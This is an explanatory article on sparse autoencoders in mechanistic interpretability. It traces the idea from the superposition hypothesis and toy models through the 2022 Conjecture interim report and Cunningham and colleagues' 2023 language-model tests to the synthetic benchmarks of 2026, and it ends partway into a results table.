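# Sparse autoencoders as a response to superposition, from the first proposals to Towards Monosemanticity

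## Superposition and the proposals for undoing it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to try to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried it on synthetic data in a 2022 interim report. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, and in October of that year Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used it to decompose part of a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. All of them were responding to superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store information.

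### Neurons and what they respond to

A neuron in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, the outputs of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons gives a vector in a 512-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron.

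Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, process text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the network maintains a vector called the residual stream, which every block reads from and adds to. A block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains the neurons. The ReLU in an MLP layer acts on each axis separately, which gives some reason to expect the properties the layer represents to line up with single neurons. Nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, any representation of this sort can be rotated without changing what the model computes, as long as the weights that read from it undo the rotation.

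Some neurons in a neural network respond to one thing, and others respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call the first kind monosemantic and the second polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons for curves and for dog heads in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as well as a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite that last neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all of them. Polysemanticity is worse in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons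 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, though some of the failures may be due to GPT-4's limitations.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### The superposition hypothesis

In the same study of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues guessed at where these neurons come from. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two don't appear together.

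Elhage and colleagues generalized the guess into the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though the exact definition is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favored "whatever a large enough network would reliably give a neuron to". The hypothesis assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

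A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fits grows exponentially with n. But this overlap causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a bit of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

Superposition causes less interference when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because sparse features are seldom present together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number h has to hold two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present independently with probability p. If h = f₁ − f₂, and the features are read back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), the reading is exact unless both are present. Then h is zero, both features are read as absent,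 and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing h is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 it reduces the expected error by a factor of 50. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

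Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy model can learn superposition in training, representing more features than it has dimensions. The model compresses a vector x of synthetic features into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss gives more weight to errors on important features. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the model represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it represents four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represents more than two.

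So superposition does occur in small networks trained on data designed to allow it. Elhage and colleagues noted that this does not establish how much superposition a real language model contains, and the question remains open. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes.

Rotation is the simplest of the other causes. If two features lie along the two axes of a two-neuron layer, each neuron is monosemantic. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. The survey also describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own, but in which the random starting weights place several features on one neuron and training leaves them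 there. A network might also represent some things nonlinearly, without a direction for each.

The distinction matters in practice because rotated features are easy to recover by finding the rotation and reversing it, but no rotation can separate more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives no concrete example of rotated features without superposition in a real model, but still argues that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

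### Three routes, and why Anthropic dropped one

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to resolve superposition. The first is to build models without it. The second is to take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete dictionary afterwards, which is a set of directions that outnumber the dimensions of the space and describe how the features lie in it. The third is to combine the two by changing the model enough to make the dictionary easier to find.

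Training a model without superposition looked feasible but likely to hurt performance. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition, but it raised the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The increase should be large in a language model because so many features are so rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses its own authors as an example. Language models know about several of them, though their names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only a fraction of their neurons on each input, seemed a possible way to limit the increase in loss.

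Searching for a dictionary of features after training does not affect the model's performance, but it has other difficulties. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and the computation is enormous. For a large model, "Toy Models of Superposition" describes factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into a dictionary perhaps a thousand times wider than the layer.

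By 2023 Anthropic had given up on the first route because neurons could be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this when they trained models with activations so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, which eliminates superposition.

They explain the result using a model with a single neuron, which either fires or does not. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

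Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty, so the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model can only spread its probability evenly over three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82.

The neuron could instead fire on both A and B. The model then gives each of their two tokens a probability of one half when the neuron fires, and does the same for the tokens of C and D when it doesn't. The loss is ln 2, about 0.69, in every case.

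Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. A signal that is on half the time carries more information than one that is on a quarter of the time, so it gives a lower cross-entropy loss, even if the neuron is harder to interpret. This result depends on having fewer neurons than features. Four neurons, one per feature, would bring the loss to zero, and mixing would gain nothing. But the premise of the problem is that features outnumber neurons, so a model that fires one neuron at a time is in much the same position as the toy example.

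Bricken and colleagues go further and doubt that any change of architecture could make a language model fully monosemantic. They base this on one small calculation and some experiments they describe only briefly, which is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. The calculation does show that removing superposition is not enough, and that the problem comes from cross-entropy loss. Under squared error, which the dictionary methods use, monosemantic neurons can do as well as polysemantic ones or better.

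### Dictionary learning

Dictionary learning means finding a set of directions such that each data vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. The idea is much older than its use on language models. Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), to explain how simple cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented patches of a scene. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so the elements have to overlap.

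Yun, Chen and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a transformer in 2021, before the toy models appeared. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, they fitted one overcomplete dictionary to the hidden vectors of all 12 layers of BERT, a Google language model with 768 numbers per token. ("Superposition" in their subtitle has its ordinary meaning of a weighted sum.) They could interpret many dictionary elements but not the individual dimensions. One element responded to the word "left". At the bottom of the network it responded equally to every sense of the word, but by layer 4 its strength alone nearly separated the verb from the other uses. A classifier using that one number reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5, against 96.3 for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. This is one word and one element chosen for display, so it is weak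 evidence about the typical element.

An overcomplete dictionary brings an ambiguity with it. Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). They sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three changes nothing. The vector (1, 0) is d₁, but it is also 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and in general

(1 + t)d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃

for every t of at least 0. Dictionary learning breaks the tie by preferring few active elements. Finding the smallest possible number of them is computationally intractable in general, so a common substitute is an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here the sum is 1 + 3t. It is smallest at t = 0, which leaves d₁ alone.

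This answer depends on the assumption of sparsity. If the network had activated the three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1, the L1 choice would be wrong, and no method could detect the error from the vector alone. Shi and colleagues use the same triangle to show the extreme case, where three equally active features produce the zero vector, just as three inactive ones do.

### The sparse autoencoder

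Classical sparse coding, including the version that Yun and colleagues used, solves an optimisation problem afresh for every vector, in many small steps. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with one pass through a network that has a single, wide hidden layer. In the form that Bricken and colleagues give, with the symbols simplified, an activation vector x goes through an encoder and then a decoder:

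f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

x′ = Df + c

The encoder subtracts c, a learned centre for the data, computes a weighted sum for each hidden unit using the matching row of E, and adds a bias a. The ReLU then makes every entry of f zero or positive, and a negative bias can keep a unit at zero when it receives only interference. The decoder adds up the columns of D, each scaled by its entry in f, and adds c back. The columns of D are the dictionary. A hidden unit together with its column is a learned feature, which may or may not match a feature of the network.

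Training minimises, on average over the data,

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, the L1 penalty pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Each column of D must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every column, without becoming any sparser. The penalty also grows with the size of an activation, so for a lone feature of true strength s, the loss is lowest when the activation is s − λ/2, which is slightly too small.

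This loss has no term for the larger network's output, so a learned feature can be interpretable without the network using it. The advantage is that a feature's effects on the output can serve as an independent check.

One encoder pass is weaker than a solver, as the triangle shows. If the rows of E are the three directions and the biases and centre are zero, the weighted sums for d₁ are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU leaves the correct values, 1, 0, 0. For d₁ + d₂ the sums are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the encoder outputs both features at half strength. A solver that minimised the L1 sum while reconstructing the vector exactly would return 1, 1, 0. No choice of encoder weights correctly recovers both every feature on its own and every pair.

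Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic algorithms, ran into overfitting, and chose the SAE, a weaker method, for two reasons. First, an SAE scales easily to very large datasets. They trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors because they thought a large and varied body of text required data on that scale. Second, they worried that a stronger algorithm, such as an iterative solver, could recover features that the network's own layers cannot extract and therefore never use. An SAE's encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so an MLP layer can plausibly extract the features an SAE finds.

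Theory gives the worry some support. According to results that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly as k², while sparse optimisation can recover them with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. At widths between these two, a good solver succeeds and a linear readout fails. Whether trained networks keep features in that range is an empirical question, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test when they repeated Anthropic's argument in 2024.

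## The 2022 interim report: recovering known features from synthetic data

A low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found a network's features, because many overcomplete dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors. For a real network, nobody has the true features to compare them with. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety lab Conjecture, avoided this problem by generating activation vectors from directions they had chosen themselves. In their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they asked whether an SAE would find those directions or others that reconstruct the data equally well. They thought the second outcome quite plausible.

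### The synthetic data

The interim report used synthetic data built from 512 random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space. These vectors were the ground-truth features, and each training example was a sum of about five of them.

To choose the active features, they first drew 512 numbers, one per feature, from a normal distribution with random correlations and converted each to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1. They multiplied these values by a factor that falls exponentially from the first feature to the last, so that some features would be much more common than others. Then they rescaled the results into probabilities that give five active features on average. They used these probabilities to decide at random whether each feature was active, and gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1.

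The correlations in the synthetic data were meant to make certain features appear together. One reader doubted that they did, because the team correlated the features' probabilities but then sampled each feature independently, which makes two features similarly common without making them appear together more often than chance. The objection holds if the team drew the probabilities only once, and their description mentions a single draw.

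The SAE had the form given in the previous section, without the centre c. Its loss was

(1/n)‖x − x′‖² + (α/m) Σ fᵢ

where n is the number of dimensions, m is the number of hidden units, and α is the L1 coefficient.

To score the result, they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For true directions t₁ to t_G and learned directions dⱼ,

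MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(tᵢ, dⱼ)

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction, then averages these over all the true features. A score of 1 means the SAE has found every feature. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. If two true features are at right angles and the SAE learns only the direction halfway between them, the score is 0.71, although the SAE has found neither feature. MMCS is also unaffected by duplicate learned directions and by errors in the strengths of the features.

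### What the SAE recovered

With 512 hidden units, one per true feature, the SAE recovered the features well for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. When α was too low, it could still reconstruct the data accurately while using the wrong directions.

For example, suppose the SAE's 512 units form 256 pairs, with each pair pointing in opposite directions along one axis of the space. The SAE can then reconstruct every vector perfectly without learning a single true feature. But about half of its units are active at any time, and for this data their activations sum to about 16, while the strengths of the true features sum to about 2.5. The L1 penalty therefore gives the true dictionary a lower loss.

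The number of hidden units mattered less. The Conjecture team got nearly complete recovery with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, though recovery declined slowly as the dictionary grew. Other researchers reproduced the synthetic results in 2023 and released their code, since the original code was proprietary.

### Three checks for when the truth is unknown

On a real network, researchers can't use the MMCS to choose α and the dictionary size, because the true features are unknown. The team therefore looked for signs that correlated with good recovery in the synthetic data.

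One sign was dead features, which almost never occurred when the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features and began to appear when either the dictionary or α became too large. The largest dictionary with no dead features had exactly 512 units, and the highest α at which it had none was 0.177, which is inside the range that worked.

The interim report also describes an effect called "loss stickiness". As the L1 coefficient α rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat and then jumped. The L1 term was also flat over a range of α, and feature recovery was good where the two flat ranges overlapped. This helped with choosing α but helped little with choosing the dictionary size.

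The last check compared dictionaries of different sizes, using the smaller one in place of the true features in the MMCS formula. The argument was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that are both large enough should agree, and agreement should peak when the smaller one has the right size. This argument has a gap, because a dictionary that is too small could correctly learn just the most common features. It would then agree with every larger dictionary while missing the rest.

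The team then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, but none of the checks was conclusive. No dead features appeared, even with 102,400 hidden units. The combined loss fell sharply at around 1,024 features and had a flat region near 32,000, but no peak. The drop may have little to do with features, since 1,024 is also the number of neurons in the layer. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so SAEs of different sizes were mostly learning different features.

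They listed several possible reasons, including dictionaries that were still too small, too little training, noise in real activations, and features without one consistent direction. They also thought the synthetic data might be part of the reason, because it had only twice as many features as dimensions.

### What the authors corrected

Taken at face value, the absence of dead features meant that the model had more than 100,000 features, or over 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of its residual stream and 100 for each neuron in the MLP layer. The team called this very weak evidence, but warned that extracting features might take more compute than training the model. In a comment written after the two 2023 papers appeared, Sharkey regretted giving a number at all, because many readers had put too much weight on it.

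Sharkey also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the L1 term by the dictionary size. Multiplying the loss by n shows that α corresponds to λ = αn/m in the notation of the previous section, so doubling the dictionary size at a fixed α halves the penalty on each activation. An α of 0.3 with 512 units is equivalent to 2.4 with 4,096. This explains a good part of why larger dictionaries needed a larger α, which the team had treated as a complication of the method. It may also help explain why no features died in the largest dictionaries, since a given α penalises each activation 200 times less at 102,400 units than at 512.

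The third correction concerned training. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge compared synthetic and real data again, using a tiny language model with six layers, a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons per MLP layer. The two sets of plots looked much more alike this time. The accompanying post, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, attributes the earlier mismatch to "severely undertrained" autoencoders. It very tentatively estimates that the third layer has between 512 and 1,024 features, of which perhaps 600 were easy to label. One feature was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

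I don't think the update settles the question of training, though, because the team also changed the synthetic data, which now had eight features per dimension, and used a smaller language model.

The learned features were not all monosemantic, either. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 features they randomly sampled for the slides as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic. A few others combined dissimilar things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

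### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Sharkey's later comment also raised a problem with the penalty itself, which should make an SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. A reader replied with a small example. An SAE with a single feature has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the activation c:

(2 − c)² + c

The derivative is 2c − 3, so the loss is lowest at c = 1.5, where it is 1.75. At the correct answer, c = 2, the loss is 2.

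This is the λ/2 reduction from the previous section, with λ = 1. Weak features lose proportionally more, and any weaker than λ/2 disappear. The effect was small in the synthetic experiment, where a lone feature loses between 0.0075 and 0.075 with 512 units and α between 0.03 and 0.3. MMCS could not have detected the loss anyway, because shortening a vector does not change its direction.

Statisticians knew of the effect long before SAEs. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trace it to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties and credit Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in SAEs in 2024. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured it on the neurons of a small language model and found that it grew worse as the penalty increased. To correct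 it, they separated the decision about which features are active from the estimate of their strengths.

Gao, la Tour and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), dropped the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations for each vector and set the others to zero. To check for shrinkage, they froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs.

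### Harder synthetic tests in 2026

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) again tested whether SAEs recover known features from synthetic data, this time with more features per dimension than in 2022. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, with 20 active on average. Their SAEs had the right number of hidden units and the right target for how many should be active, so a poor choice of either setting could not explain a failure.

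They tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active features across a batch of vectors, so the number can vary from one vector to the next. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the data without the rest.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. But they regard its success as an artifact of the simple setup, because on a real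 language model TopK had no comparable advantage over SAEs with partly random weights.

In a second version, the probability that a feature was active ranged from about 6 percent down to 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages count every feature equally, whether rare or common. If an SAE recovered exactly the most common 7 to 9 percent of features, they would account for 50 to 59 percent of all activations in this data. The most common 43 percent would account for nearly 99 percent. So TopK missed more than half of the features but few of the activations. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a researcher is looking for rare features.

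*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at once. The features are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 hidden units because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models always contain more features than an SAE has room for.

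They treated each hidden unit as a detector for the true feature closest to it. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was again available. Here too, good reconstruction did not reliably indicate good feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, explained the most variance but did badly at finding the true features.

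When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, TopK came first, with an MMCS of 0.64 to 0.83, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 to 0.38. The two teams used different scores and training settings, so the numbers aren't comparable. But one design came first in one study and last in the other on the same data, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

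### Why the results differ

The later tests differ from the 2022 experiment in several ways, and neither team started from the 2022 data and changed one property at a time. Still, three designs failed on features that were equally common and independent of one another, so failure does not require rare features or correlations.

Crowding is a better candidate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure it by the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between a feature and its nearest neighbour, which is about 0.15 in their benchmark. The same calculation gives about 0.20 for the 2022 data and 0.36 for the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When directions are that close together, many different sets of 20 directions can approximate any given vector, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well without finding the true set. Real models may be less crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion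 features in a model with some 2,000 dimensions would give about 0.15.

The SAEs in the 3,200-feature experiment also differed from those of 2022. None of the four designs used the L1 penalty used in 2022, so the experiment did not directly test the original method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did include L1 SAEs. These did poorly on every measure in a variant with deeper hierarchies, but came closest to the true directions when the strength of each feature varied widely, a result the researchers could not explain.

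A further difficulty on real networks is that nobody knows how many features are active at a time. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* illustrates this with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, all at right angles, so there is no superposition. A BatchTopK SAE recovered every feature when it could use 11 at a time, the true average. When it could use only one, it learned mixtures of features that reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary under the same limit. If two features usually appear together and the SAE can use only one direction, a blend of the two leaves a smaller error than either alone.

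## Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 tests on language models

The interim report's MMCS can't be used to score an SAE trained on a language model, because it requires a list of the model's true features and no such list exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) instead measured how well a short description of a learned feature predicts when the feature activates, and how few learned features they had to edit to change a model's answer in a chosen way. Sharkey was one of the five authors. The machine learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2024 with the names in a different order, so some later work cites it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

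### The autoencoder

The interim report had used MLP activations, but Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia-70M has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream.

Their SAE had tied weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder share one matrix M:

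f = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Mᵀf

Each row of M has length one and is both the direction that represents a feature and the set of weights that detects it. The team expected the two to be nearly the same anyway, and tying them halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction to interpret. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP activations. The encoder in the first section's triangle example was also tied, and it picked up interference from every overlapping feature. In Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder, only the bias can suppress that interference, and the trained biases were always negative.

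The L1 term was α Σ fᵢ, without the division by dictionary size that Sharkey later regretted. Training used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on a single GPU. This was orders of magnitude less compute than training the language models had needed, despite the interim report's warning about compute.

### How the interpretability score works

The score comes from a procedure for single neurons that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published earlier in 2023. For each learned feature, Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the numbers, and asked it to describe when the feature activates.

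GPT-3.5 then received the description and ten other fragments, and predicted the feature's activation on each token. Five of the fragments contained high activations. The other five were chosen at random from fragments in which the feature's activation varied. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The team skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. This excluded features active in fewer than about one fragment in 2,500, although rare features should be the easiest to store in superposition.

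Among the first five features in one layer's dictionary, the highest score, 0.57, went to one that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. Another, described as responding to legal terms and court case references, sounds like it represents a single concept but scored only 0.19. So a feature can be predictable without being monosemantic. A low score can also be due to the description or to GPT-3.5 rather than the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise this as a general objection to scores that depend on a written explanation.

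### Learned features against other directions

The team scored 150 features from an SAE with twice as many hidden units as input dimensions, and 150 from each of four alternatives. The first two alternatives were the axes of the residual stream (the "neuron basis") and random directions. The third was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to each other along which the data vary most. The fourth was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data's values are as statistically independent as possible.

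In the early layers, the SAE's features scored far higher than any alternative, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, and that some are best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. The axes scored no better than random directions, as expected if they are not special directions.

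The comparison slightly favored the SAEs. A PCA direction is active on about half of all possible vectors, while an SAE feature is active only above a threshold. When the team limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per vector as an SAE, the gap narrowed only slightly. ICA was also trained on less data, because the team had no version that ran on a GPU. According to a comment under the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, ICA was trained on 10 to 50 times fewer examples than the SAEs.

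Including high-activation fragments also makes prediction easier. With random fragments alone, all the scores were much lower, but the SAE's features still scored higher than the others, especially in the early layers.

### Why high scores do not show superposition

Dictionaries with fewer directions than the space has dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones. The directions in such a small dictionary can all be at right angles to each other. The features could therefore be rotated away from the axes without any superposition, and an SAE that found them would still score better than the axes.

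ICA is good at undoing a rotation if the features are independent, but it cannot learn an overcomplete dictionary. If rotation were the only problem, ICA should have done about as well as the SAE in every layer. It did worse in the early layers, which is some evidence for superposition, though ICA's smaller dataset or correlations between features could also explain the gap.

The case for superposition therefore depends on the number of features. Cunningham and colleagues point out that larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the activations, and that their features are about as interpretable as those of smaller ones. On the residual stream, with suitable settings, a dictionary could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some stopped activating.

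However, an SAE can have more live features than the network has features. Suppose a network has just two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active at strength 1. Representing (1, 1) with two units gives an L1 penalty of 2. A third unit pointing halfway between them can represent it alone with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors three directions where the network has two, and all three would be easy to describe. A tied encoder can't implement this solution exactly, because the first two units would also activate on (1, 1), but the penalty still pushes training toward it.

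### Editing the model's answer

The second test used indirect object identification, in which a model is told that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and has to supply the name "Bob". The team wanted to make the model respond as if the sentence had named Vanessa instead of Bob, by changing as few learned features as possible.

They first ran the model on the Vanessa sentence and saved each feature's activation gⱼ at every token. Then they ran it on the Bob sentence up to the same layer, where the activations were fⱼ, and replaced each residual stream vector x with

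x + Σ (gⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

where the sum covers only the features chosen for editing and dⱼ is a feature's direction. The rest of the model then ran as usual. To measure success, they used the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those for the Vanessa sentence, which is zero when the two are identical. A search algorithm ranked the features by how much editing them helped, averaged over 50 examples.

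At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing SAE features achieved the same effect as editing PCA components, but with fewer and smaller edits. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty (α = 0) had no such advantage, so the penalty contributed to it.

SAEs with a higher α could not get as close to the target, however many features the team edited. Editing every feature gives the Vanessa vector plus the SAE's reconstruction error on the Bob sentence, minus its error on the Vanessa sentence, and a higher α makes these errors larger. A full set of PCA components has no such error.

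This is better evidence than the interpretability scores that the model uses the learned directions, because the SAE was not trained to find directions that affect the model's output. But the test covered only one simple task with 50 examples, and PCA is a weak baseline because it is not designed to find sparse directions.

One learned feature shows the same thing on a small scale. It activates mostly on apostrophes and weakly on some other punctuation. When the team ablated it, the score for "s" as the next token fell more than any other token's, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete possessives and words like "let's". Other features covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The team found this feature by looking for those that responded most to a particular apostrophe. It ranked third, after one tied to an unusually large residual stream dimension and one for names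 like O'Brien. It is a good example of a learned feature, but little evidence of how common such good features are.

### What the SAEs missed

When the team replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, and a value of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 25 tokens. The loss therefore rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47. This shows that the SAE failed to reconstruct a part of the activations that affects the model's predictions, and descriptions of the SAE's features don't cover that part.

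The method worked less well on MLP layers. Many learned features were more interpretable than the neurons, but outside the early layers a large share of the dictionary was dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. The sparsity penalty cannot be the only cause, since many features died even without it (α = 0). The team's explanation is that the nonlinearity leaves much of the activation space empty, so a feature can get stuck where it almost never activates. Fewer features died when the encoder and decoder had separate weights.

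Accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no kink in the curve like the "loss stickiness" of the interim report. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

### SAEs with frozen random weights

The random baseline in 2023 was a set of untrained directions. Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test in 2026, alongside their synthetic experiment, by training SAEs with some weights held at or near random values. They argued that an ordinary SAE should clearly beat these if training finds meaningful features.

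They built three baselines on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with a 2,304-dimensional residual stream, using 73,728 hidden units. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps its random decoder directions fixed, but its encoder learns when each unit should activate. The frozen-encoder baseline keeps its random detection weights fixed and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen-decoder baseline lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

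A fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, 0.72 on probing and 0.72 on causal editing, while the best baseline scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. Interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model, given a unit's description, predicts whether the unit activates on a piece of text. Probing measures how well the single most relevant unit identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing swaps activations to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

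These scores did not all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder gave the interpretability and editing scores, and the frozen decoder gave the probing score. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
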